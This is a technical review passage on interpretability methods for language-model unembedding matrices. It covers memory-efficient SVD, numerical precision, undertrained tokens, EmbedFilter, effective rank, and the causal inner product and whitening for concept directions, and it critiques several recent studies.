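With 16,000 tokens per block, the program loads only 229 MB at a time. Computing all sixteen products takes $2Vd^2$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{12}$, operations, which takes a third of a second on a GPU that sustains 20 trillion operations per second. The eigendecomposition of their sum adds at most 0.2 trillion operations. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $W_U$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

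By default, PyTorch's SVD function returns a square $V \times V$ matrix $U$, which would again take 262 GB. Setting `full_matrices=False` avoids this. With that setting, Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the 32-bit unembedding matrices of three models directly, without first computing the small matrix. The largest of these matrices takes 2.4 GB, and Miyashita reports running times of minutes on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

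The analyst also has to decide which version of $W_U$ to decompose. Subtracting the mean row $\bar{w}$ removes the shared component that softmax ignores. The model's final normalization also multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight, and folding these weights $\gamma$ into $W_U$ gives directions for the normalized state before that scaling. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, makes both adjustments. Neither requires a second pass over the vocabulary, because the small matrix simply becomes

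$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(W_U^{\top}W_U - V\,\bar{w}\bar{w}^{\top}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$$

If the mean row is long, it is safer to subtract it from each block first, for the same reason as with activations.

### What squaring does to small singular values

The small matrix has the square of $W_U$'s condition number, and this costs accuracy at the bottom of the spectrum. Take three tokens in a model of width two:

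$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 10^{-4} & 0 \\ 0 & 10^{-4} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 10^{-8} & 1 \\ 1 & 1 + 10^{-8} \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of $W$ are about 1.41 and 0.0001. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 1 are $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so the diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ round to 1 and its smaller eigenvalue becomes zero. A direct SVD of $W$ in the same precision would find the smaller singular value to within about 0.1%.

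The relative error of a singular value obtained this way is roughly $\frac{u}{2}(\sigma_1/\sigma_i)^2$, where $u$ is the rounding unit. In 32-bit arithmetic, this error is 0.03% for a singular value 100 times smaller than the largest, 3% for one 1,000 times smaller, and about 50% for one 4,000 times smaller.

Directions with small singular values can still strongly affect a model's predictions. Xu tested this on ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 passages of web text. In each final hidden state, Xu replaced the component along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values by its average over other passages. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The most likely next tokens tend to differ along these directions. After "She poured the milk into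 the", a small shift between the logits of "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction, whereas a large shift among thousands of implausible tokens has almost no effect on it. A tenth of the passages accounts for most of the resulting increase in loss.

If those directions matter, there are two remedies. The simpler is to accumulate the small matrix in 64-bit numbers, which doubles its size to 103 MB and makes singular values usable down to about one hundred-millionth of the largest. On a consumer graphics card that performs half a trillion 64-bit operations per second, the sum takes about 13 seconds.

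The other remedy, a QR factorization, avoids squaring. It writes $W_U = QR$, where $Q$ has perpendicular unit columns and $R$ is a $d \times d$ triangular matrix. Multiplying by $Q$ preserves lengths, so $R$ has the same singular values and right singular vectors as $W_U$, and an ordinary SVD of $R$, which takes 51 MB, gives both. The factorization can also be done in blocks, without storing $Q$. The program factors the first block, stacks its triangular factor on top of the next block, factors the result, and continues to the end of the vocabulary. The arithmetic is again about $2Vd^2$, plus about 15% for the stacking when each block holds 16,000 tokens, but GPUs run QR more slowly than plain matrix products.

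Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, and rounding to that format adds random noise with singular values of about 0.15% of $W_U$'s root-mean-square singular value. Components with singular values below that level mostly reflect rounding error, even if the decomposition is exact.

### Loadings and nearest tokens, block by block

Once the program has the directions, it can go back to the rows to find which tokens lie along them. The loading of token $t$ with row $w_t$ on direction $p_i$ is

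$$u_{ti} = \frac{w_t \cdot p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The loadings of all 256,000 tokens on 30 directions take up 31 MB. The program can also process one block at a time and keep only the 20 highest and 20 lowest tokens for each direction. It should keep both ends because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and a different library or machine may return the same vector with the opposite sign.

Finding a token's nearest neighbors does not require an SVD. After scaling every row to length 1, the program multiplies each block of rows by the query token's row and keeps the best matches, which takes 1.8 billion operations for the whole vocabulary. Finding neighbors for every token takes $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or about 24 seconds at 20 trillion operations per second, plus the time to select the matches. The program computes the similarities in 16,000 × 16,000 tiles of 1 GB each and discards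 each tile after updating the neighbor lists. With 20 neighbors per token, the resulting table takes 41 MB.

Many questions concern only a small part of the vocabulary. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) centers and whitens all of Gemma's unembedding vectors, then computes dot products only among tokens that match entries in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The centering and whitening still use the full vocabulary, but the matrix of dot products covers only the selected words and would take 4 MB for 1,000 of them.

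### Tied, unused and distributed rows

Some models use tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix both turns input tokens into vectors and scores output tokens. This saves memory but complicates interpretation, because a cluster of similar rows may reflect how the model represents those tokens as input as well as how it predicts them. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained small models both ways. In the largest, the average cosine between rows was 0.56 with tied embeddings and 0.66 without.

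Vocabularies also contain tokens that rarely or never occurred in training, and matrices often have padding rows that correspond to no token. At each training step, softmax pushes down the scores of all tokens except the correct one. Tokens that never occur all receive nearly the same push, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use this similarity to find undertrained tokens. In models with tied embeddings, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused, rank all other tokens by cosine distance from that average, and test the closest 2% by prompting the model to repeat each token. For untied models, they rank tokens by the length of their input vectors. In Gemma 2B, 3,161 of 5,117 candidates failed the test, and in Llama 3 8B, 556 of 2,540 did.

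These rows can distort a decomposition. A thousand identical rows of length 1 produce a singular value of at least 31.6 on their own, so a leading direction may mostly separate under-trained tokens from the rest. Zero padding rows contribute nothing to $W_U^{\top}W_U$, but centering turns each of them into $-\bar{w}$, which does contribute. The analyst should remove padding before computing the mean and repeat the analysis without under-trained tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) restricts its analysis to the most frequent tokens, on the grounds that the rest of the vocabulary is poorly estimated.

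In large models, $W_U$ may be split across several GPUs. If each of eight GPUs holds 32,000 rows, each can compute a 51 MB product from its rows, and adding the eight products gives the exact total. For the QR route, each GPU sends its triangular factor to one GPU, which factors the 411 MB stack. Each GPU also finds the top tokens among its rows, and the program converts local row numbers to token numbers and merges the eight lists. A split by columns is less convenient, because the product needs every pair of coordinates and most pairs lie on different GPUs. Redistributing the matrix by rows first requires moving at most 3.7 GB once.

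### Reading token clusters from singular vectors

Miyashita took the first 30 singular vectors of each model, listed the 20 tokens with the highest loadings on each vector, and computed the average pairwise cosine similarity of those tokens' rows.

| Model | Rows × columns | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Mean cosine over 30 vectors | Top tokens of the vector listed as most coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
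| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 0.14 | Punctuation and function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | 409.7 | 107.2 | 0.39 | English with the old long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | 135.4 | 22.9 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

Many of the clusters are easy to recognize. In GPT-OSS, one vector's top tokens are words such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", while another's are an underscore followed by a single letter. In Gemma, the most coherent cluster has an average cosine of 0.88 and consists of spellings from books printed before the nineteenth century, in which a letter resembling "f" stands for "s". The paper gives the first GPT-OSS vector a score of 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix, so the exact scores may be unreliable.

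Miyashita infers from the Gemma cluster that old books made up a substantial part of the training data. The decomposition cannot establish this, because it weights the rows of rare and common tokens equally. The spellings entered the vocabulary because they occurred in the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training text. Land and Bartolo's account offers another explanation for the high cosines, which is that tokens the model seldom sees drift in a similar direction. Comparing the cluster with the rows of known unused tokens would help decide between the two explanations.

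The differences between the three spectra are similarly hard to interpret. Miyashita describes Qwen's steep drop after the first singular value and GPT-OSS's gentle decline as distinct "design philosophies". However, the study decomposes uncentered matrices, so the first singular value may largely reflect the mean row, which has no effect on the softmax output. The statistics of text also produce steep spectra. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the eigenvalues of an embedding covariance decay as a power law when token frequencies follow one.

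Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, the clusters stayed the same and the coherence scores changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, the second singular vector's top tokens changed from brackets to words in several languages. Miyashita attributes this to a remapping of the vocabulary during fine-tuning, but it could also be because Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are close together, all between 14.3 and 22.9. When singular values are this close, a small change in the weights can mix or reorder their vectors while hardly moving the subspace they span. Comparing the whole subspaces would distinguish between these explanations.

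Miyashita also found offensive vocabulary in both versions of Qwen and proposes using the method to audit models for safety before release. The audit can show which tokens exist and which have similar rows, but it provides little evidence of how readily the model produces them, because every vocabulary entry has a row and the analysis never runs the model.

In the same paper, Miyashita also proposes a score for detecting "glitch tokens", which make models behave erratically. For each token $v$, the score sums $\sigma_k|u_{vk}|$ over all directions $k$. Since $\sigma_k|u_{vk}| = |w_v \cdot p_k|$, this is the sum of the absolute values of the token row's coordinates in the singular basis, and it lies between the row's length and $\sqrt{d}$ times that length. The score flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS, including one well-known glitch token and many reserved entries. Ranking rows by length might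 do about as well without any decomposition, but Miyashita did not compare the score with labeled glitch tokens or with simpler measures.

### EmbedFilter and frequent tokens

A stronger test is to remove some singular directions and observe the effect. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with using a language model's final hidden states as text embeddings. When the researchers decoded these states with $W_U$, the top tokens were mostly words like "the" and "in", whatever the text was about.

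To find out where this came from, they counted token frequencies in a large open corpus and used the pseudoinverse of $W_U$ to construct a hidden state whose logits approximate the logarithms of those frequencies. They then removed one singular direction at a time from this state and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these logits the most.

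Their method, EmbedFilter, keeps only directions from the middle. Expressing the filtered vectors in those directions reduces their number of dimensions while preserving the distances between them exactly. The team tested it on 49 datasets from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, with two ways of prompting each model. When the filter kept half of the directions, the average score rose by between 1.7 and 6.5 points in all six combinations of model and prompt. With Llama, keeping only 512 of 4,096 dimensions raised the score from 53.5 to 56.6 under one of the prompts.

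The ablations on Qwen, which all halve the number of dimensions, show that the two ends do not play equal parts:

| Directions removed | Average MTEB score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1 |
| Largest and smallest singular values (EmbedFilter) | 54.6 |
| Smallest singular values only | 53.2 |
| Largest singular values only | 47.5 |
| Middle of the spectrum | 47.1 |

Removing the bottom half of the spectrum achieves more than two thirds of the gain, while removing the top half makes the embeddings worse. For Mistral, the researchers shifted the band they kept to start at the 128th direction, so the filter again removed mainly small singular values. The very largest singular values may appear to matter partly because of how the average state is constructed. Log-frequencies are all negative, and this common offset would load heavily on the first singular vector if that vector mostly reflects the mean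 row. Centering the logits and $W_U$ would settle whether the offset contributes.

The results for the smallest singular values are consistent with Xu's, although the two studies seem to recommend opposite things. Xu found that pairs of frequent tokens differ along the directions with the smallest singular values many times more than pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Next-token prediction needs those differences, because the plausible candidates are often common words. In all ten of Xu's models, deleting the 5%, 10% or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values from $W_U$ raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. Distinguishing "the" from "a" matters little for text search, so deleting the same directions can improve it.

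EmbedFilter also scored higher than whitening to the same number of dimensions (54.6 against 53.0), and it needs no sample of text. That comparison covers one model and one prompt. The experiments support using the filter to improve embeddings, but they do not show that it removes only frequent-token directions.

### Effective rank and model performance

The spectrum can also be summarized in a single number, the effective rank. Earlier work on the Pythia models linked a low effective rank of $W_U$ to poor performance, especially to the decline of small models late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this link by training 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate, learning rate schedule and amount of training text.

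They compute effective rank from the singular values instead of the eigenvalues, which gives 1.89 instead of 1.65 for the four-token example. Another of their measures is the average cosine between all pairs of rows. This appears to need a token-by-token matrix, which would take 10 GB for their vocabulary of 50,304. But if $s$ is the sum of the rows after scaling each to length 1, the average is

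$$\frac{\lVert s \rVert^2 - V}{V(V-1)}$$

and a program can compute it in one pass, storing a single vector.

Across all the models, higher effective rank was associated with lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). Controlling for the training settings weakened the correlation to −0.13 (another table in the appendix gives −0.26), and it was no longer statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and training tokens did not improve the prediction. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, and the smallest models did best with weak weight decay. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum.

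The Pythia result also failed to generalize. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M except for the arrangement of its attention and feed-forward blocks. Pythia's effective rank dropped sharply late in training as its loss rose, but neither happened in the new model. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, reached a low effective rank without a rise in loss, so low rank is not enough to make the loss rise.

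The design can't entirely rule out that the spectrum affects performance, because controlling for a training setting hides any effect that setting has through the spectrum. The researchers recommend experiments that change the rank directly and hold everything else fixed. Their models are also narrow, with at most 768 coordinates, and effective rank varied less with batch size in the larger ones. The spectrum was a useful warning sign in one test, where 4-million-parameter models trained with low weight decay had extremely low effective rank. Their loss was good at full precision, but rounding their weights to fewer bits damaged them severely.

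## The causal inner product: measuring concept directions by the unembedding covariance

The singular value decomposition of $W_U$ relies on ordinary lengths and angles, and so does the cosine between two concept directions. A model's predictions do not determine those angles. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $B$, replace each token's row $w_t$ with $Bw_t$, and replace each final hidden state $h$ with $B^{-\top}h$. Every logit stays the same:

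$$(B^{-\top}h)^{\top}(Bw_t) = h^{\top}w_t$$

Four tokens in a model of width two show how the angle between concept directions can change. Let the unembedding rows be $(0,0)$ for "king", $(2,0)$ for "queen", $(2,2)$ for the French "roi" and $(4,2)$ for "reine". Going from a male word to its female counterpart adds $(2,0)$ in both languages, and going from English to French adds $(2,2)$. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71. Now let $B$ send $(x,y)$ to $(x-y,\,y)$. The gender direction is still $(2,0)$, but the language direction becomes $(0,2)$, so the two are perpendicular. Both versions of the model assign the same probabilities in every context, so the predictions do not determine whether the angle between gender and language is 45 or 90 degrees.

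*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Euclidean angles have no meaning for a researcher who treats the two versions above as the same model.

Fewer transformations are allowed if the architecture has to stay fixed. In Llama and Gemma models, once an analyst folds the learned weights of the final normalization into $W_U$, the hidden states lie on a sphere, and in general only rotations and reflections keep them on it. These preserve angles, so fixing the architecture also fixes the Euclidean angles, but that is no reason to expect those angles to track meaning.

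### From separable concepts to an inverse covariance

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive an inner product from requirements about meaning. They begin with binary concepts such as male⇒female, illustrated by word pairs like "king" and "queen". They assume that the difference between the two words' unembedding rows is, for every such pair, a positive multiple of one direction $g$. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then a multiple of $h \cdot g$, where $h$ is the hidden state, so $g$ can serve as a linear probe.

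A steering vector $v$ for gender, by contrast, should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" when added to a hidden state, without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". So $v \cdot g$ must be positive when $g$ is the gender direction and zero when $g$ is the language direction.

The word direction $g$ itself can fail this test. In the example, adding $(2,0)$ to the hidden state raises the logit of "queen" by 4, but it also raises those of "roi" by 4 and "reine" by 8, which pushes the model toward French. The vector $(2,-2)$ passes because it adds 4 to the logits of both female words and leaves those of the male words unchanged.

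Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, as the four words show, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not. They call an inner product $g_1^{\top}Mg_2$ "causal" if it is zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, such a matrix $M$ maps each word direction to its steering vector, $v = Mg$.

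Finding $M$ directly from this definition would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if two concepts are separable, their scores $v_1 \cdot w$ and $v_2 \cdot w$ are uncorrelated when $w$ is the row for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that the token is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

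The derivation also supposes that there are $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix $G$, scaled so that each has $g^{\top}Mg = 1$, and let $\Sigma_U$ be the covariance of the rows of $W_U$. Orthogonality and the lack of correlation then give

$$G^{\top}MG = I, \qquad G^{\top}M\Sigma_U MG = D^{-1}$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. The first equation gives $M = (GG^{\top})^{-1}$, and substituting this into the second gives $\Sigma_U = GD^{-1}G^{\top}$. If $D$ is the identity, $M$ is exactly $\Sigma_U^{-1}$.

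In the example,

$$\Sigma_U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_U^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ by the gender direction $(2,0)$ gives $(2,-2)$, the steering vector that worked.

The argument does not require $D$ to be the identity. A symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. Orthogonality between all pairs of $d$ concepts fixes only $d(d-1)/2$ of them, and setting $D = I$ fixes the remaining $d$. Other choices of $D$ keep the basis concepts orthogonal and change only the lengths of their steering vectors. But they also change the angles between concepts that are not separable, such as two forms of the same verb, so a causal cosine of 0.6 between two such concepts depends partly on the choice of $D$.

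### How well the premises hold

Park and colleagues tested their framework on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. To check whether the word pairs for each concept share a direction, they estimated the direction from all the pairs except one and projected the remaining pair onto it. The pairs aligned with their concept much better than random word pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats").

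The samples are small because both words in a pair must be single tokens. "Princess" is excluded because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". Male⇒female has 11 pairs and pronoun⇒possessive has four. Some tokens also have more than one use, such as "est", which is both a French word and a piece of "estuary".

Whether a full basis exists is much harder to check, since it would take 4,096 mutually separable concepts. Read strictly, the definition of separability also excludes many pairs of the 27 concepts. For example, no word can be both a past-tense verb and a capital city, so there is no set of words in which verb⇒past and country⇒capital can both vary.

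For the assumption about random tokens, Park and colleagues plotted scores over the whole vocabulary. The scores for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb forms were correlated. This check adds no independent evidence, because they computed the steering vectors as $v = \Sigma_U^{-1}g$, and then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_1 \cdot w,\; v_2 \cdot w) = v_1^{\top}\Sigma_U v_2 = g_1^{\top}\Sigma_U^{-1}g_2$$

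The covariance of the scores is the causal inner product itself, so the plot repeats the orthogonality test in another form.

In the steering experiment, adding $\Sigma_U^{-1}g$ for male⇒female to the final hidden state after "Long live the" moved "queen" to the top of the predictions without changing the odds of "King" over "king". But adding $v$ to a final hidden state changes the log-odds of two tokens by exactly $v \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$ in every context, so the result confirms that the inner products are near zero and is little evidence about the rest of the network. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from $W_U$ alone, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia contexts. This result is more independent, but it uses $h \cdot g$ and doesn't involve $M$.

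The direct evidence for $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ is a table of inner products between all pairs of concepts. Most are close to zero, and the larger ones form sensible blocks of verb forms and languages. The larger values are the informative ones, because whitening makes typical cosines small whatever the tokens mean. The whitened rows have a mean squared length of $d$, and the mean squared dot product between two different rows is at most $d$, so typical cosines are around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2.

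The causal inner product captures semantic structure better than the Euclidean one. In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean inner product already makes most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, which surprised Park and colleagues. But it gives frequent⇒infrequent a high similarity to many unrelated concepts, and it does not show the link between English⇒French and French⇒German. The causal inner product corrects both problems. In Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product captures semantic structure. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tied embeddings may explain why the Euclidean one fails there.

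The comparison includes only two methods, so it doesn't show that the full covariance is necessary. A few dominant directions in Gemma's unembedding could make unrelated concepts look alike, and removing just those directions might help as much as inverting $\Sigma_U$. Delisle and Tan found that removing one direction from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B worked about as well as whitening them.

### One pass over the vocabulary

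The causal inner product compares tokens across the entire vocabulary, but the matrix it needs is only $d \times d$:

$$\Sigma_U = \frac{1}{V}W_U^{\top}W_U - \bar{w}\bar{w}^{\top}$$

A program can accumulate the unembedding covariance $\Sigma_U$ from blocks of rows of $W_U$, as in the previous section. For Gemma 4 31B, with 262,144 tokens and a width of 5,376, $\Sigma_U$ takes 116 MB. The pass over $W_U$ takes $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or under a second on a GPU that sustains 20 trillion per second. After one Cholesky factorization of $\Sigma_U$, each concept direction needs only a linear solve. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the time for the pass but doesn't change the time for the later steps.

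For vectors on the hidden-state side, an analyst doesn't even need $\Sigma_U$. Since $v = \Sigma_U^{-1}g$, the causal length of a concept can be written as $g^{\top}\Sigma_U^{-1}g = v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$, and

$$v^{\top}\Sigma_U v = \frac{1}{V}\left\lVert (W_U - \mathbf{1}\bar{w}^{\top})\,v \right\rVert^2$$

$v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$ is the variance, across all tokens, of the logit changes that $v$ causes. The program multiplies $W_U$ by $v$, subtracts the mean of the result and averages the squares. For Gemma 4 31B, it performs 2.8 billion operations and stores one vector of 262,144 numbers. In the four-word example, the vector $(2,-2)$ changes the logits by 0, 4, 0 and 4. The variance of these changes is 4, which equals $v^{\top}\Sigma_U v$.

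Computing word directions requires the inverse of $\Sigma_U$, which an iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can apply using only products of $\Sigma_U$ with a vector. Each step multiplies a vector by $W_U$ and then by its transpose, without building $\Sigma_U$. Building $\Sigma_U$ takes as much computation as $d/2$ steps, or 2,688 for Gemma 4 31B, so the solver saves time only for a few directions. It is more useful when the $d \times d$ matrix does not fit in memory, which is rare at current widths.

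Differences between rows of $W_U$ are measured with $\Sigma_U^{-1}$, and differences between hidden states are measured with $\Sigma_U$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same rule with two maps into a shared space, $A$ for token vectors and $A^{-\top}$ for hidden states. If $A = \Sigma_U^{-1/2}$, token vectors are whitened, while hidden states are multiplied by $\Sigma_U^{1/2}$, which stretches the directions that whitening shrinks.

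### Centering, ridge terms and token weights

Using the inverse covariance makes the inner product independent of the arbitrary matrix $B$. Replacing each row $w_t$ with $Bw_t$ turns each direction $g_i$ into $Bg_i$ and $\Sigma_U$ into $B\Sigma_U B^{\top}$, and these changes cancel in $g_1^{\top}\Sigma_U^{-1}g_2$. Several common variations on the formula lose this invariance or change the assumptions behind it.

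Centering subtracts the mean row from every row of the unembedding matrix. Without it, the inner products depend on a component that all rows share, which has no effect on the model's softmax output. The inverses of the centered and uncentered covariance matrices differ by a rank-one matrix, and the difference is largest for concepts that align with the mean row.

A ridge term $\tau I$ also breaks the invariance, because it adds the same amount along every axis of the model's own coordinates. The usual reason for adding one is weaker here, because $\Sigma_U$ is computed over the whole vocabulary and so, unlike an activation covariance, has no sampling error. A small ridge term is still sensible, because the smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma_U$ may reflect rounding in the released weights, and the inverse amplifies the noise in a concept direction averaged from four word pairs.

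**The token set** affects the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. In the four-word example, the measured cosine between gender and language is exactly the negative of their correlation across tokens, so it is easy to see what happens when the vocabulary is less tidy:

| Vocabulary | Correlation of "female" and "French" | Measured causal cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Four words, equal weights | 0 | 0 |
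| "Reine" is not a single token | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| "King" is also a token, with the same row as "king" | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Frequency weights: king 60%, queen 20%, roi 10%, reine 10% | 0.22 | −0.22 |

The directions are the same in every row of the table, but changing the tokenizer or the weighting makes two separable concepts no longer orthogonal. Real vocabularies are full of capitalized duplicates, word fragments and tokens that the model hardly saw in training, so analysts often restrict the set of tokens they use to compute the covariance. No choice of tokens is neutral, because even the full vocabulary depends on the data the tokenizer's designers used.

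**Frequency weights** replace the uniform average over tokens with an average over text:

$$\bar{w}_p = \sum_t p_t w_t, \qquad \Sigma_p = \sum_t p_t (w_t - \bar{w}_p)(w_t - \bar{w}_p)^{\top}$$

Here $p_t$ is the relative frequency of token $t$ in a corpus. Whitening with $\Sigma_p$ is called Zipfian whitening, after Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common word occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. These weights almost eliminate the influence of undertrained tokens, but they also concentrate the estimate on a small number of common tokens. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens that follows Zipf's law, the 268 most common tokens hold half the weight. The resulting matrix mainly describes how function words and punctuation differ, and its small eigenvalues are more fragile.

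The frequency-weighted version is also invariant to $B$, so invariance is no reason to prefer either version. The derivation favors uniform weights because Park and colleagues state their assumption for tokens drawn from the vocabulary. They warn that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, where French sentences could happen to be about men more often. Frequency weights are useful for measuring how much a direction matters for the tokens a model usually produces. Using the model's predicted probabilities in a particular context as the weights gives the Fisher metric.

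### Hierarchies of concepts

Many concepts have no natural opposite. A word either names an animal or it doesn't. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to these cases. They whiten the rows of $W_U$, so that the causal inner product becomes an ordinary dot product, and represent each concept by a vector $\ell$. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the word names an animal at all. From this they derive that a broad concept is orthogonal to the step that leads to a narrower one:

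$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish should form the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. The team reported both patterns in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 WordNet concepts. The method covers only single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

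A critique on the online forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the orthogonality and the polytopes turn up practically everywhere, including where they should not. A short calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that whitened token vectors all have length $L$ and are perpendicular to one another, which is roughly true of most pairs. Let $p$ be the average of $n$ token vectors and $c$ the average of any $m$ of those $n$. Then

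$$p \cdot c = \frac{L^2}{n} = p \cdot p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

The $n$ tokens need not be animals, or have anything in common. If concept vectors are averages, a set and its subset satisfy the hierarchical relation automatically in a high-dimensional whitened space. An informative control would therefore compare the real categories with random sets of tokens nested in the same way, not just with unrelated sets.

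*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* accepts that the geometry is real but offers a simpler explanation for it. Words that are close in the WordNet hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and this association weakens roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences, therefore produces vectors whose dot products depend on tree distance.

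The eigenvectors of the resulting Gram matrix split the tree from coarse to fine. For a seven-word tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the study fits dot products of $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,r}$ at tree distance $r$. The largest eigenvalue is then about 3.5, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second eigenvalue is 2.7, and its eigenvector separates plants from animals. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.8, and their eigenvectors separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

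The same pattern appears in whitened Gemma 2B unembeddings and in word2vec vectors, which the study builds without whitening. Hierarchical structure therefore doesn't depend on the causal inner product, or on the model keeping concepts separate so that they can be steered cleanly. But the study's coarse-to-fine splits are a looser property than exact orthogonality, so they explain why a hierarchy is visible without confirming the 2025 theory in detail.

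Stronger support for whitening seems to come from sparse autoencoders. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed an autoencoder in which each general feature, such as marriage, has its own small autoencoder for specific ones, such as engagement and divorce. As a test case, they trained it on the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2 2B, after discarding about 70,000 rare or meaningless tokens. It learned features such as cities and royal titles when the rows were whitened, but its features had no coherent meaning when they were not.

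Muchane and colleagues judged this by looking at examples and gave no numbers. Two of the four authors, Park and Veitch, also developed the causal inner product. The reported contrast is stark enough that some transformation of the rows probably helps, but comparing whitened with unwhitened rows cannot separate the effect of the full inverse root from that of subtracting the mean or removing one dominant direction. In their main experiment, Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion hidden states from a middle layer, scaled to length 1 but not whitened, and still found hierarchical features.

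### *Concepts Whisper*: whitening with random eigenvectors

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to carry concept directions from one language to another. Plain Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best matches two sets of vectors. Their variant first whitens each set, using the second-moment matrix of that language's token rows. To test whether the eigenvectors themselves mattered, they ran a control that kept the true eigenvalues and replaced the eigenvectors with random ones.

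Across 17 models and four language pairs, true whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with random eigenvectors did so in 51.0% ($p = 0.95$ for the difference). Leaving out the one pair that included English did not change the result. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, not from the specific eigenvectors of the covariance.

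Both versions won about half the time, however, with average improvements of only about 0.001. When whitening has almost no effect, the test has little power to show whether the eigenvectors matter. One reason for the small effect may be the ridge term of 0.1, which the formula adds directly to the second-moment matrix. The singular values that Miyashita reports for Gemma 2 2B, one of the 17 models, imply eigenvalues over the full vocabulary of 0.66 for the first direction and 0.045 for the second. With this ridge term, whitening would scale every direction after the first by nearly the same factor, between 2.6 and 3.2. Apart from that overall scaling, the vectors would change little, whichever eigenvectors the program used.

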